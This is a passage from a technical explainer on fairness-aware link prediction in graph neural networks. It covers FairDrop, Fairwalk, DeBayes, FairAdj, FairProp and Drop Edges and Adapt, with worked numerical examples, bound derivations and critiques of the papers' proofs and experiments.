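The number of edges per node may also explain part of the contrast. A paper in their version of Citeseer has 3.5 edges on average, and a paper with three same-topic edges loses all of them in 42% of the copies at δ = 0.25. A Facebook user in their data has 44 friends on average and will almost never lose all their same-gender edges. The two experiments also used different kinds of model, so we can't tell from them whether the number of edges contributed to the contrast.

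*FairWire* (2024), an independent study, tested FairDrop with δ = 0.16, the default in the released code, and with δ = 0.25. The lower value, which makes the bias weaker, gave the better balance of fairness and accuracy on all four networks, two of citations and two of products that Amazon customers often bought together.

Theory suggests much higher values of δ. *FairWire* derives an upper bound on the difference between the groups' vectors. One term of the bound is smallest when the ratio of each group's same-group edges to its cross-group edges matches the ratio of the group's size to the size of the rest of the network. Two groups of equal size would need equal numbers of same-group and cross-group edges. In Cora, which has seven topics, about 82% of the edges would have to be cross-topic, which means setting δ to about 0.45 and deleting 78% of the edges. The bound doesn't include accuracy,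 and on Citeseer the AUC fell sharply well before that point.

Even if parity is the only goal, adding weight to cross-group edges helps only up to a point, as Li and colleagues note about their own bound. Averaging multiplies the gap between two groups by roughly one minus the sum of their cross-group shares. If everyone has nine friends, all from the other group, and is also included in their own average, both shares are 0.9 and the factor is −0.8. The groups then swap places and stay almost as far apart as before. On a dense network with two groups, δ = 0.5 can have this effect.

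A sensible search would therefore cover values from about 0.1 to 0.3 over several random splits, and record both the AUC and the chosen fairness measure on validation edges. In a sparse network, it would also count the nodes that lose all their edges in a typical copy.

### Several groups and several attributes

FairDrop works with any number of groups, because it marks each edge only by whether its two nodes are in the same group. For the same reason, it cannot correct an imbalance between groups. If a site suggests A–A pairs far more often than B–B pairs, FairDrop still deletes both types of edge at the same rate, so a small group loses as large a share of its few same-group edges as the majority does.

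To handle several attributes, such as gender and nationality, Spinelli and colleagues propose making a separate table of marks for each and alternating between them during training. With two attributes and δ = 0.25, an edge between people who match on both survives in a quarter of the copies, and an edge between people who differ on both survives in three quarters. If two people match on only one attribute, their edge survives in a quarter of the copies for that attribute and three quarters of those for the other, or half overall, so the two corrections cancel out. Spinelli and colleagues say that alternating may not be the best approach, and they did not test it.

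### The version for random walks

Some systems first compute a vector for each node and then use the vectors to predict links. A common method, node2vec, starts many random walks from every node, moving at each step to a random neighbour. It then trains a small neural network to give similar vectors to nodes that appear close together in the walks. In a segregated network, the walks rarely leave a group, so the vectors record group membership. To counter this, FairDrop draws a new thinned network for every batch of walks.

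Spinelli and colleagues compared this version with two other methods, Fairwalk and DeBayes. Rahman, Surma and colleagues introduced Fairwalk in 2019, and it changes the walk itself. At each step, the walker picks one of the groups present among the neighbours with equal probability, then a random neighbour from that group. In an ordinary walk, a walker at Ana's node moves to Eva one time in three. In Fairwalk it does so one time in two, and with FairDrop at δ = 0.25 about two times in three, if Ana has any friends left after edges are dropped.

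Fairwalk deletes no edges. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025) illustrates this with a network of 34 members of a karate club. In our example, Fairwalk affects only Ana and Eva, and changes nothing for people like Ben, whose two friends share his nationality. On Instagram data from London and Los Angeles, Rahman and colleagues found that it reduced the variance in suggestion rates between types of pair by 61% to 91%. In *DeBayes* (2020), however, Buyl and De Bie found no significant effect on a sparse co-authorship network. They suspect that many authors in that network had co-authors from only one group.

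Their own method, DeBayes, changes a model's prior instead of editing edges or walks. The model predicts edges from this prior, which gives each pair of nodes a probability before the model has any vectors, and from the vectors, which account for whatever the prior leaves unexplained. During training, the prior reflects how many neighbours each node has in each group, so it already accounts for Ben's friendships with compatriots and his vector doesn't have to encode his nationality. For prediction, Buyl and De Bie replace this prior with one based only on each node's number of neighbours. The training prior can cover several attributes at once, whereas they found no simple way to extend Fairwalk to more than one.

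### Whether a classifier can recover the attribute

Spinelli and colleagues tested the vectors by training classifiers to guess each node's group from its vector. If a classifier does no better than chance, it can't recover the group from the vectors, though another classifier might. Buyl and De Bie had used the same test earlier, calling it representation bias, and scored it with AUC, where 50% is chance. Spinelli and colleagues describe their score as balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the groups, but their formula weights each group by its size, which would make it ordinary accuracy. However, they report scores of exactly 20.0% with five groups and 50.0% with two, which are what balanced accuracy gives when a classifier always guesses the same group.

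They added a harder version for links, in which the classifier takes the vectors of two connected nodes and predicts the group of each. Buyl and De Bie left Africa and Antarctica out of their DBLP co-authorship network because so few authors worked there, so results on this network can't show how the methods treat the smallest groups. The table gives the results for a neural network, which was usually the best of the three classifiers at recovering the attribute.

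| Method | DBLP: continent from one vector | DBLP: from a linked pair | DBLP: link accuracy | Facebook: gender from one vector | Facebook: from a linked pair | Facebook: link accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairDrop | 34.4% | 71.7% | 88.1% | 49.9% | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| DeBayes | 63.9% | 77.4% | 91.2% | 58.9% | 91.6% | 98.5% |
| Fairwalk | 74.2% | 81.9% | 93.5% | 58.9% | 99.5% | 97.6% |
| Chance | 20% | 20% | – | 50% | 50% | – |

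On both networks, FairDrop hid the attribute best in single vectors but had the lowest link accuracy. It took 50 seconds on DBLP, compared with about 280 seconds for Fairwalk and 33 minutes for DeBayes. On the three citation networks, the neural network recovered a paper's topic from FairDrop's vectors 40% to 59% of the time. This was less often than with the other two methods but still well above chance (14% to 33%).

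The ranking depends on the classifier. With logistic regression, which can only separate groups by a straight boundary, DeBayes scored 20.0% on DBLP, exactly chance, and FairDrop scored 31.6%. But the neural network recovered the continent from the same DeBayes vectors 63.9% of the time. Buyl and De Bie had also found that a non-linear classifier could still separate the continents well. A chance score from a weak classifier therefore doesn't show that the information is gone, and only the strongest available classifier gives a meaningful result.

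On Facebook, the classifier scores 99% on linked pairs and 49.9% on single vectors. Spinelli and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the extra information in the relationship between two nodes, but memorisation seems a likelier explanation for a score this high. Each Facebook user appears in dozens of edges, so if the test splits edges and not people, almost every user in the test set also appeared in the training data, with the correct answer. DBLP authors have three or four edges each, and the score there is lower. Testing on people who were kept out of training altogether would show which explanation is right.

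It is also hard to tell how much of FairDrop's advantage comes from the bias in its deletions, because these comparisons include neither plain node2vec nor node2vec with unbiased dropout. Walks on a network with most of its edges missing could produce vectors that are less informative about everything, and the lower link accuracy is consistent with that. The Facebook experiment with different values of δ is better evidence, since gender became harder to recover while the AUC rose.

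Vectors that hide the attribute do not guarantee fair predictions either. Li and colleagues prove that if the score of a pair is a dot product, the parity gap is at most Q × d, where d is the distance between the average vectors of the two groups and Q is a limit on the length of any vector. But the bound concerns only averages, and it doesn't cover the classifiers that Spinelli and colleagues used to predict links. On a network of film ratings, Buyl and De Bie's vectors revealed gender no better than chance, yet the gaps in their predictions stayed well above those of a random predictor.

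Mattos and colleagues go further and argue that vectors without group information can make bias harder to correct. In the network of eight people, Ben and Fay have mirror-image positions. If everyone starts with the same features, a GNN gives the two identical vectors, and no classifier could use those vectors to tell their nationalities apart. But the GNN then has to give Dan and Ben the same score as Dan and Fay, so it cannot raise the scores of cross-group pairs that the network underrepresents.

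### What FairDrop assumes

Like most fairness measures, FairDrop needs to know every node's group. If the network doesn't record groups, researchers may have to infer them. Rahman and colleagues inferred the gender and race of Instagram users by running their profile photos through Face++, a commercial face-analysis service. They kept only users for whom the confidence score of the top guess was at least 20 percentage points higher than that of the next.

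Wrong labels weaken the correction. Suppose there are two groups and each person's label is wrong with probability e, independently of everyone else's. An edge gets the wrong mark when exactly one of its ends has the wrong label, and the effective bias becomes

δ × (1 − 2e)².

If one label in ten is wrong, a δ of 0.25 has the same effect as a δ of 0.16. If errors are more common in one group, the correction is also weaker for that group's edges. Missing labels need a separate rule, such as dropping unlabelled people's edges at the neutral rate of 50%.

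FairDrop's other assumption is that the skew comes from homophily. The method deletes same-group edges whether or not a network has too many of them. In Pokec-n, where about 54% of friendships already join people of different genders, δ = 0.25 would raise that share to 78%. Spinelli and colleagues also point out that unfairness can come from node features or edge weights, neither of which FairDrop changes. If everyone in one group ran more hours than anyone in the other, the vectors would reveal nationality even if the graph had no edges. Franco, D'Amato and colleagues (2024), in *Fair graph representation learning*, therefore combine biased edge dropout with a separate step that cleans the node attributes.

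FairDrop drops every same-group edge with the same probability, although some edges carry far more of the group signal, or far more useful information, than others. Spinelli and colleagues name a more selective choice of edges as future work. Two of them later pursued this in *Drop Edges and Adapt* (Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane, 2023), which trains a small neural network to choose which edges to delete.

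## Learning fairer edge weights

FairAdj keeps every edge and learns a weight for each one, instead of dropping edges at random. Li and colleagues introduced it together with dyadic fairness. The method rests on two theoretical results. The parity gap can be large only if the average vectors of the two groups are far apart, and averaging over neighbours changes that distance by an amount that depends on the edge weights.

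### Why the average vectors matter

In Proposition 4.1, two nodes with vectors v and u have the score

g(v, u) = vᵀΣu.

The matrix Σ can give some directions more influence than others. It must be positive-definite, meaning that vᵀΣv is positive for every vector v except zero. If Σ is the identity matrix, the score is the ordinary dot product, for which the previous section gave the bound Q × d: the limit on the vectors' length times the distance between the groups' average vectors, μ₀ and μ₁. In general, the bound also includes ‖Σ‖₂, the largest factor by which Σ can stretch a vector:

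ΔDP ≤ Q × ‖Σ‖₂ × d.

The proof is short. If we pick two nodes independently, one from each group, their expected score is μ₀ᵀΣμ₁. Two nodes from group 0 have an expected score of μ₀ᵀΣμ₀, and two from group 1 have μ₁ᵀΣμ₁. The individual vectors have dropped out, leaving only the averages. If w₀ and w₁ are the shares of same-group pairs that come from each group, the parity gap is the absolute value of

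(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ (w₀μ₀ − w₁μ₁).

The first bracket has length d and the last has length at most Q, which gives the bound. For two groups of equal size and an ordinary dot product, the gap is exactly d²/2. Making the averages equal is therefore enough to close the gap in dot products, but the proposition does not cover the sigmoid function that turns them into final scores.

### One round of averaging on eight nodes

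Li and colleagues illustrate the next step with their own eight-node graph. Nodes 1 to 4 form one group and nodes 5 to 8 the other. Each node has a single feature and is linked to itself, and all weights are equal.

| Node | Neighbours | Value before averaging | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 1, 7 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 6, 7, 8 | −12 | −5.6 |
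| 6 | 4, 5 | −8 | −4 |
| 7 | 3, 5 | −10 | −4 |
| 8 | 5 | −10 | −11 |

The group averages start at 10 and −10 and end at 6.15 and −6.15, so the distance falls from 20 to 12.3.

Theorem 4.1 gives a range for the new distance. Its proof first assumes that every node sits exactly at its group's average. Under that assumption, the distance is multiplied by the factor from the first section, α′ = 1 − (β₀ + β₁), where β₀ and β₁ are the groups' average cross-group shares, measured by weight. Nodes 1 to 4 have shares of 1/5, 0, 1/3 and 1/3, which average 0.217, and the other group mirrors them. So α′ is 0.567 and the predicted distance is 11.3. The actual distance is about 1 higher, mostly because nodes 1 and 5 have extreme values and contribute to their groups' averages.

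The theorem replaces the individual shares with a few totals.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| n₀, n₁ | number of nodes in each group | 4 and 4 |
| b₀, b₁ | number of nodes in each group with at least one cross-group neighbour | 3 and 3 |
| m | total weight of the cross-group edges, counting each edge once | 3 |
| D | largest total weight at any node, including its link to itself | 5 |
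| σ | largest difference between any entry of a node's vector and the same entry of its group's average | 2 |
| M | number of entries in each vector | 1 |

A node without cross-group neighbours has a share of 0, and no share can exceed 1, so β₀ is at most b₀/n₀. No node has a total weight above D, so β₀ is at least m/(D × n₀). The same holds for group 1. Li and colleagues take the absolute values of the two resulting limits on α′:

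α₁ = | 1 − (m/D)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) |,

α₂ = | 1 − b₀/n₀ − b₁/n₁ |.

If α_min is the smaller of these and α_max the larger, the theorem states that the new distance d′ satisfies

max(α_min ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖∞ − 2σ, 0) ≤ d′ ≤ α_max ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖₂ + 2√M σ.

Here ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector and ‖·‖∞ is its largest entry, ignoring signs. With one feature, the two are equal. In the example, α₁ is 0.7 and α₂ is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6 and 0.7 × 20 + 4 = 18. The actual distance of 12.3 lies between them.

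With equal weights of one third on itself, node 1 and node 7, node 3 has a new value of 4. If the weights are instead 0.25 on itself, 0.25 on node 1 and 0.5 on node 7, its new value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. The first group's average then falls to 5.28 and the distance d to about 11.4, so the gap in dot products, d²/2, falls from 75.6 to 65.3.

Node 2 cannot benefit in the same way because its only neighbour is node 1. Any weights would leave its value between 10 and 12, far from the other group. Reweighting depends on people who already have a contact in the other group.

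The limits are much wider when the members of each group differ a lot. In the running example from the first section, the groups' average running hours start 2 hours apart, but σ is 3 because Ben runs 8 hours a week in a group that averages 5. The upper limit on the gap after averaging is 7.75 hours, so the theorem does not guarantee that averaging brings the groups closer, although the gap does shrink to 1.7 hours. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting may not help much when the groups start close together relative to σ. The theorem therefore shows which features of a graph matter, but it is little help in predicting how large the improvement will be.

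### An error in the lower bound

The lower bound supports the claim that reweighting can't achieve arbitrarily small gaps while preserving the graph's structure. But the last step of the proof contains an error. It shows that α′ lies between two limits, then takes the smaller of their absolute values as the smallest possible absolute value of α′. This is wrong if the limits have opposite signs, because α′ can then be zero.

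A four-node graph shows the consequence. Nodes a and b are in one group and have the value 10, and nodes c and d are in the other and have the value −10. An edge of weight 1 joins a and c, and each has a self-loop of weight 1. An edge of weight 2 joins b and d, and each has a self-loop of weight 2. Half of each node's weight is on its self-loop and half is on its edge to a node with the opposite value, so all four values and the distance become 0.

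For this graph, m is 3, D is 4, σ is 0, and every node has a cross-group neighbour. This gives α₁ = |1 − 3/4| = 0.25 and α₂ = |1 − 1 − 1| = 1. The stated lower bound is 0.25 × 20 = 5, but the true distance is 0. Without the absolute values, the limits on α′ are −1 and 0.25, and the true α′ of 0 lies between them.

The upper bound still holds, because the larger of the two absolute values is a valid maximum. For the lower bound, α_min should be corrected to 0 whenever the limits have opposite signs. In the eight-node graph, the limits are −0.5 and 0.7, so the corrected theorem guarantees no minimum distance, rather than a minimum of 6.

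Part of the argument about limits still holds. If b₀/n₀ + b₁/n₁ is less than 1, both limits are positive and no choice of weights can bring α′ below 1 minus that sum. In the network of Ana, Eva and their friends, one person in four in each group has a friend of the other nationality, so α′ is at least 0.5. Reweighting is limited in networks like this one, where few people have any contact with the other group. Where at least half of each group has such contact, the right weights can remove any limit the theorem sets.

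Li and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which trains the GNN to produce vectors from which a second network can't identify a node's group. It reached smaller parity gaps than FairAdj but lost more accuracy. They attribute FairAdj's larger gaps to the limit in the theorem. That explanation works for networks with little mixing, but on well-mixed networks the cause could equally be the algorithm, which makes a limited number of changes to the weights and alternates them with training for accuracy.

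### How FairAdj learns the weights

FairAdj measures the parity gap directly and adjusts the edge weights to reduce it, rather than minimising the theorem's bound. The base model is a variational graph autoencoder, a two-layer GNN that learns to reconstruct the network's edges from the node vectors. An extra term in its loss keeps the distribution of the vectors close to a standard bell curve.

1. Divide each row of the adjacency matrix A by its total, so that the row sums to 1. The result is Ã, whose rows contain the weights each node uses for averaging.
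2. For T₁ steps, hold Ã fixed and adjust the GNN's learned weights W to predict edges better.
3. For T₂ steps, hold W fixed and adjust Ã. Each step computes the dot product of every pair of nodes, takes the difference in average between same-group and cross-group pairs, and moves the entries of Ã in the direction that reduces it.
4. After each change to Ã, replace every row with the nearest row whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1.
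5. Return to step 2 until W and Ã stop changing.

The finished model uses the learned Ã to make predictions, but step 2 still trains it to reconstruct the edges of the original matrix A. The method changes how information flows through the network but leaves the training targets skewed, so step 2 can restore some of the gap that step 3 removes.

Step 3 changes only entries that were nonzero in A, so FairAdj never adds an edge. Li and colleagues chose this rule to protect accuracy, since added edges could carry information between people who have no connection. The rule is also why node 2 stays where it is. FairAdj computes a score for every pair of nodes, which is probably why Mattos and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried it on their largest networks.

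Requiring each row to sum to 1 keeps training stable. Li and colleagues report that training "exploded" (the numbers grew out of control) when they left Ã unconstrained. If every row summed to 1.5, one layer could make the vectors 1.5 times as long. Two layers could make them 2.25 times as long, and their dot products would then be about five times as large. The gradients that guide training would grow too. When every row takes a true average, no entry in a node's new vector can exceed the largest value among the node and its neighbours.

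The rule also prevents a useless solution in which all the weights shrink to zero. Every vector and dot product would then be zero, which would remove the parity gap but also give every possible link the same score.

### Projecting one row by hand

Node 3 illustrates steps 3 and 4. Suppose the GNN has one layer and only averages, so the gap in dot products is d²/2. Raising node 3's weight on a neighbour with value x changes the average of node 3's group by x/4 per unit of weight, so the gap changes at a rate of 12.3 × x/4. This rate is 30.75 for node 3 itself (x = 10), 36.9 for node 1 (x = 12) and −30.75 for node 7 (x = −10).

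With a step size of 0.015, the row changes from (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) to

(−0.128, −0.220, 0.795).

This is no longer an average, because two weights are negative and the total is 0.447. Dividing by the total would leave the negative weights in place. FairAdj instead adds the same number λ to every entry and sets any that remain negative to zero, choosing λ so that the result sums to 1. *Projection onto the probability simplex* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2013) describes this method and proves it correct.

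To find λ, we sort the entries 0.795, −0.220 and −0.128 from largest to smallest, which gives 0.795, −0.128 and −0.220. For each j, we then compute the shift that would make the first j entries sum to 1 and check whether the jth entry would be positive after that shift.

| Entries kept (j) | Shift needed | jth entry after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.795 = 0.205 | 1.000 |
| 2 | (1 − 0.667)/2 = 0.167 | 0.039 |
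| 3 | (1 − 0.447)/3 = 0.184 | −0.036 |

The largest j that passes is 2, so λ is 0.167. Adding it to the original row and setting the negative entry to zero gives (0.039, 0, 0.961), the closest row to the original that meets the constraints. Sorting takes most of the time, so the method is fast even for people with many friends. The printed FairAdj algorithm divides by ρ, the symbol for the activation function, when calculating the shift, but it should divide by γ, the number of entries kept.

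Node 3 now gives node 1 zero weight, so learning weights can effectively delete an edge. The deletion applies in one direction only, because FairAdj treats each row separately. Node 1 still gives a fifth of its weight to node 3. A later step can restore the deleted edge, since FairAdj bans new edges only between pairs that were unconnected in the original network.

### When more cross-group weight makes things worse

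This step was too large. Node 3's value falls from 4 to −9.2, which is close to the other group's mean before averaging. If all eight rows take a step of the same size, the group means move from 6.15 and −6.15 to about −3.9 and 3.9, so the groups swap sides and are still 7.7 apart. A step a third as large would leave them 5.2 apart without a swap.

Two groups meet when β₀ and β₁ add up to 1. Adding more cross-group weight after that separates them again, as in the dense network described in the previous section. In the eight-node graph, each share starts at 0.217, so adding cross-group weight can bring the groups much closer before this happens.

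Li and colleagues warn that α₁ approaches 1 when the total cross-group weight is either very small or as large as possible. But at the maximum weight, the formula gives the size of the smaller group divided by that of the larger, which is 1 only if the groups are the same size. If one group is four times as large as the other, α₁ is 0.25.

FairAdj can correct an overshoot. Once cross-group pairs score higher on average than same-group pairs, the direction that reduces the gap reverses, and the next step lowers the cross-group weights. FairDrop, which follows a fixed rule, keeps favouring cross-group edges at the same rate. But FairAdj's penalty is the plain parity gap, which can miss differences between A–A and B–B pairs. Li and colleagues tested the method on networks with up to seven groups, but their theory covers only two.

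### Setting the balance between fairness and accuracy

Many fair training methods add a fairness penalty to the loss and let the designer choose its weight. FairAdj has no such weight. Li and colleagues instead control the balance between fairness and accuracy through T₂, the number of fairness steps in each round. More steps move Ã further from the original network, which should reduce both the parity gap and accuracy.

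T₂ doesn't always have this effect. On the university network UNC28, settings of 5 and 20 gave almost identical parity gaps (1.53 and 1.57 points) and AUCs. The weights may have settled within the first five steps. A designer who wants a different balance on such a network may have to change something other than T₂.

The step size for Ã is an obvious candidate, since a few large steps can move the weights as far as many small ones. When Oldenburg and colleagues reran FairAdj, they used one learning rate for the GNN throughout but chose the matrix's learning rate separately for each dataset. Comparing T₂ values between datasets therefore means little unless the step sizes are known. T₁ also matters, because it determines how long the GNN trains on the new weights before they change again.

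Li and colleagues also give no proof that training converges. Steps 2 and 3 have different objectives, and neither minimises a single combined loss, so training could settle at a compromise or keep moving back and forth. Subramonian suggested studying this question and comparing the method with an alternative that leaves the edge weights alone and instead projects the node vectors so that the group averages are never more than a chosen distance apart.

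### Equalising the groups inside the averaging layers

*FairProp*, from October 2026, takes a similar approach. It argues that edges carry both useful information and information about group membership, so changing them to remove the group information also disturbs the useful information. It therefore leaves the adjacency matrix unchanged and corrects the vectors after each round of averaging.

It also extends the theory. *FairWire* had already generalised Proposition 4.1 to more than two groups, but only for raw dot products. Users see rankings or probabilities based on the sigmoid of the dot product, and reweighting can affect the gap in sigmoid scores differently from the gap in dot products. In the eight-node graph, giving node 3 its new weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 reduced the gap in dot products by 14%, but the gap in sigmoid scores fell only from 1.00 to 0.96. Most dot products were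 so large in magnitude that their sigmoids were already close to 0 or 1.

For two groups, *FairProp* proves that the gap in sigmoid scores satisfies

ΔDP ≤ ¼ Q ‖Σ‖₂ [d + (2w₀ + 1)s₀ + (2w₁ + 1)s₁].

The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid function. As before, w₀ and w₁ are each group's share of the same-group pairs. The spread within each group is measured by s₀ and s₁, the square root of the sum of the variances of all the entries of that group's vectors. With more than two groups, d becomes twice the largest distance between any two group averages, and every group adds a term for its spread.

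The bound includes two sources of unfairness, the difference between the groups' averages and the spread within each group. Even if the averages are equal, spread can produce different average scores, because the sigmoid function compresses large values more than small ones. Li and colleagues' bound has no term for spread, since spread doesn't affect an average of plain dot products.

*FairProp* builds on APPNP, an existing GNN that separates learning from averaging. A small neural network first turns each node's features into a vector without using the graph. The model then repeats the update

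H ← (1 − γ)SH + γH⁽⁰⁾,

where H is the table of current vectors, H⁽⁰⁾ the vectors from the first stage, S a rescaled adjacency matrix and γ a number between 0 and 1. Each round mixes a node's neighbourhood average with its starting vector. Mathematically, it is one step towards vectors that vary smoothly along edges while staying close to where they began.

After every round, *FairProp* moves each node's vector h by

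h ← h + (overall average) − (average of the node's group).

This is the smallest change that makes all the group averages equal. In the eight-node graph, it subtracts 6.15 from the averaged values of nodes 1 to 4 and adds 6.15 to those of nodes 5 to 8. The new values are −0.55, 4.85, −2.15 and −2.15 in the first group, and the same numbers with opposite signs in the second. Node 2, which reweighting could not help, moves from 11 to 4.85, and the distance between the group averages is exactly 0.

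The gap in dot products is then 0 as well, but the gap in sigmoid scores is still 0.09 if we count each node's pairing with itself, as the bounds do. All of that remaining gap comes from spread within the groups. The bound for this example is about 14, which is too loose to predict a gap that cannot exceed 1. Like Theorem 4.1, it is useful only for showing what to control.

*FairProp* applies the correction at every round so that the next round can spread its effects along the edges. It proves that the repeated updates converge to the smoothest vectors that satisfy the constraint. A single correction at the end would also equalise the averages, but it ignores the graph and mostly moves the smaller group's vectors. If a minority makes up 5% of the nodes, its vectors move 95% of the distance between the two averages, while the majority's move 5%. The paper shows that almost all of the loss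 in accuracy is then in the minority group.

A designer can adjust the method by allowing the group averages to differ by up to a set tolerance in each entry, so that only entries with a larger difference change. The designer can also penalize the spread within groups to reduce the remaining gap, but in the tests, the gap reached zero only when the penalty was so strong that the AUC had collapsed. With equal averages and no spread, every node would have the same vector.

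On the three citation networks, correcting the averages alone cut the parity gap substantially.

| Network | APPNP: AUC | APPNP: parity gap | *FairProp*: AUC | *FairProp*: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.8% | 3.1 points | 89.7% | 0.3 points |
| Citeseer | 88.5% | 1.4 points | 87.5% | 0.2 points |
| PubMed | 95.7% | 8.1 points | 94.2% | 0.3 points |

FairAdj had a higher AUC than FairProp on all three networks but left a larger gap. Some other methods narrowed the gap even further but lost more accuracy.

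These are strong results on the measure *FairProp* targets, but they don't include subgroup gaps or the mix at the top of a ranking. They also come only from citation networks. The gaps for Cora can't be compared with those in earlier sections, because the earlier ones come from other models and a larger version of the network.

The two methods also differ in when they need group labels. FairAdj uses them during training and stores their influence in the learned weights. *FairProp* needs them whenever it computes vectors, including after training, because each correction depends on the node's group. A site that is allowed to use sensitive data to audit and train a model, but not to produce individual suggestions, could therefore use FairAdj but not *FairProp*. But someone who joins the site after training has no learned row in FairAdj's matrix, while *FairProp* can compute a vector for them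 as soon as the site has their features, connections and group.

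## Learning which edges to delete, and repairing the graph before training

*Drop Edges and Adapt* (DEA), by Spinelli and colleagues, trains a small neural network to choose which edges to delete, combining FairDrop's deletions with FairAdj's learning. Other methods replace the adjacency matrix before training, and some add edges that were not in the original graph.

### A network that scores edges

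DEA takes a GNN already trained to predict links and fine-tunes it, continuing the training with a changed goal. Each epoch of fine-tuning has five steps.

1. The GNN computes a vector for every node from the full network.
2. For each edge, a small neural network called the Sampler takes the vectors of the two ends and outputs a number z. The higher z is, the more likely the edge is to survive.
3. Random noise turns each z into a decision to keep or delete the edge.
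4. The GNN computes new vectors and scores from the thinned network.
5. The prediction error and a fairness penalty together update the weights of both the GNN and the Sampler.

The difficulty lies in step 3. Training relies on gradients, which describe how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight. A tiny change in z usually leaves a yes-or-no decision as it was, so the gradient would be zero and the Sampler would learn nothing. DEA therefore computes a soft decision first, using the Gumbel-sigmoid trick:

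m̃ = sigmoid((z + G) / τ).

G is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and τ is a setting called the temperature. DEA keeps the edge (1) if m̃ is at least 0.5 and deletes it (0) otherwise. The GNN makes its predictions with this 1 or 0, but the gradient calculation uses the slope of m̃, as if m̃ had not been rounded. This is called a straight-through estimator.

Since m̃ reaches 0.5 exactly when z + G reaches 0, the probability of keeping an edge is 1 − exp(−eᶻ), which is 31% for z = −1, 63% for z = 0 and 93% for z = 1. The temperature τ doesn't change these probabilities, but it affects how much the Sampler learns from each edge. If z + G is 0.3 for one edge and 4 for another, the slopes of m̃ are 0.05 and 0.04 at τ = 5, but 0.24 and 0.02 at τ = 1. Spinelli and colleagues lower τ from 5 to 1 during fine-tuning, so the Sampler adjusts all edges at similar rates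 at first and mainly those with z + G near 0 by the end.

The Sampler has two layers of 128 units, regardless of how many edges the network has. It does not take group labels as input, so a site needs them only to calculate the penalty during fine-tuning.

### The covariance penalties

The penalties adapt an earlier method for fair classifiers, which limited the covariance between the sensitive attribute and a person's distance from the decision boundary. A neural network's boundary has no simple shape, so Spinelli and colleagues replace the distance with the margin β = ŷ − δ. Here ŷ is the predicted score of an edge and δ is the threshold above which the system predicts a link (not the δ of FairDrop). Their simpler penalty is

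CovM = | (1/|E|) × Σ (e − ē) β |,

where the sum runs over all |E| edges, e is 1 for a same-group edge and 0 for a cross-group edge, and ē is the average of e. The table applies it to four friendships from the network of eight people, with made-up scores and a threshold of 0.5.

| Edge | Score ŷ | Margin β | e | e − ē | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
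| Cal–Dan | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Eva–Fay | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.025 |
| Ana–Eva | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.150 |

The products add up to 0.3, and dividing by four gives a CovM of 0.075.

Because the values of e − ē add up to zero, the threshold cancels out, and CovM equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average score between same-group and cross-group edges, where p is the share of same-group edges. Here that is 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.075, the same number as before. CovM is therefore a rescaled parity gap, but it covers only existing edges, not unconnected pairs. The scaling weakens the penalty in segregated networks, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the edges are same-group and about 0.05 when 95% are. A segregated network therefore needs a larger penalty weight λ for the same effect.

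The other penalty, CovG, should protect each group separately. For every group k, it sets eᵏ to 1 if at least one end of the edge belongs to k:

CovG = | (1/(|E||S|)) × Σ Σₖ (eᵏ − ēᵏ) β |,

where |S| is the number of groups. In the example, the covariance is 0.05 for Ana's group, whose edges score higher than the rest, and −0.125 for Eva's group, whose edges score lower. Adding them and dividing by two gives a CovG of 0.0375, exactly half of CovM.

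This happens in every network because a same-group edge counts for one group and a cross-group edge counts for two, which makes the sum over the groups equal to the covariance in CovM with its sign reversed. CovG as printed is therefore CovM divided by the number of groups, and it cannot detect an imbalance that CovM misses. Taking the absolute value for each group before adding would fix this and give 0.0875 here.

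Spinelli and colleagues found that CovG did slightly better overall and suggest that it is more expressive. On the citation network Citeseer, the gap in how much each group takes part in the predicted links was 9.6 points with CovG and 11.1 with CovM, but the parity gap was 26.9 points with CovG and 25.3 with CovM. If their code follows the formula, these differences can come only from the choice of λ and chance.

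### What each part of DEA contributes

To separate the effects of the Sampler and the CovM penalty, Spinelli and colleagues fine-tuned a GNN on Citeseer with one or both switched off. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Version | AUC | Parity gap | Participation gap | Subgroup gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler and penalty | 88.4% | 25.3 | 11.1 | 46.7 |
| Penalty only | 87.8% | 30.9 | 13.4 | 48.5 |
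| Sampler only | 88.0% | 29.3 | 11.9 | 51.0 |
| Neither | 88.6% | 45.2 | 20.5 | 73.6 |
| Both, trained from scratch | 88.2% | 45.5 | 21.2 | 73.0 |

The penalty alone narrowed the parity gap by 14.3 points, the Sampler alone by 15.9, and the two together by 19.9. Their effects overlap, so either one alone achieves most of the combined reduction.

The Sampler helps even without the penalty, which is surprising because it then learns only to improve link prediction. The noise in its decisions might work like dropout, but random edge dropping widened the parity gap of an ordinary GNN on Citeseer from 42.6 to 44.9 points. A better control would delete the same number of edges at random during fine-tuning.

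In the bottom row of the table, the GNN, the Sampler and the penalty trained together from the start, and the parity gap was no better than with neither the Sampler nor the penalty. Giving the Sampler the papers' word features instead of the untrained GNN's vectors barely helped (44.3 points), so those vectors don't seem to be the main problem. DEA's gains on Citeseer therefore depend on starting from a trained model, but the experiment doesn't show why.

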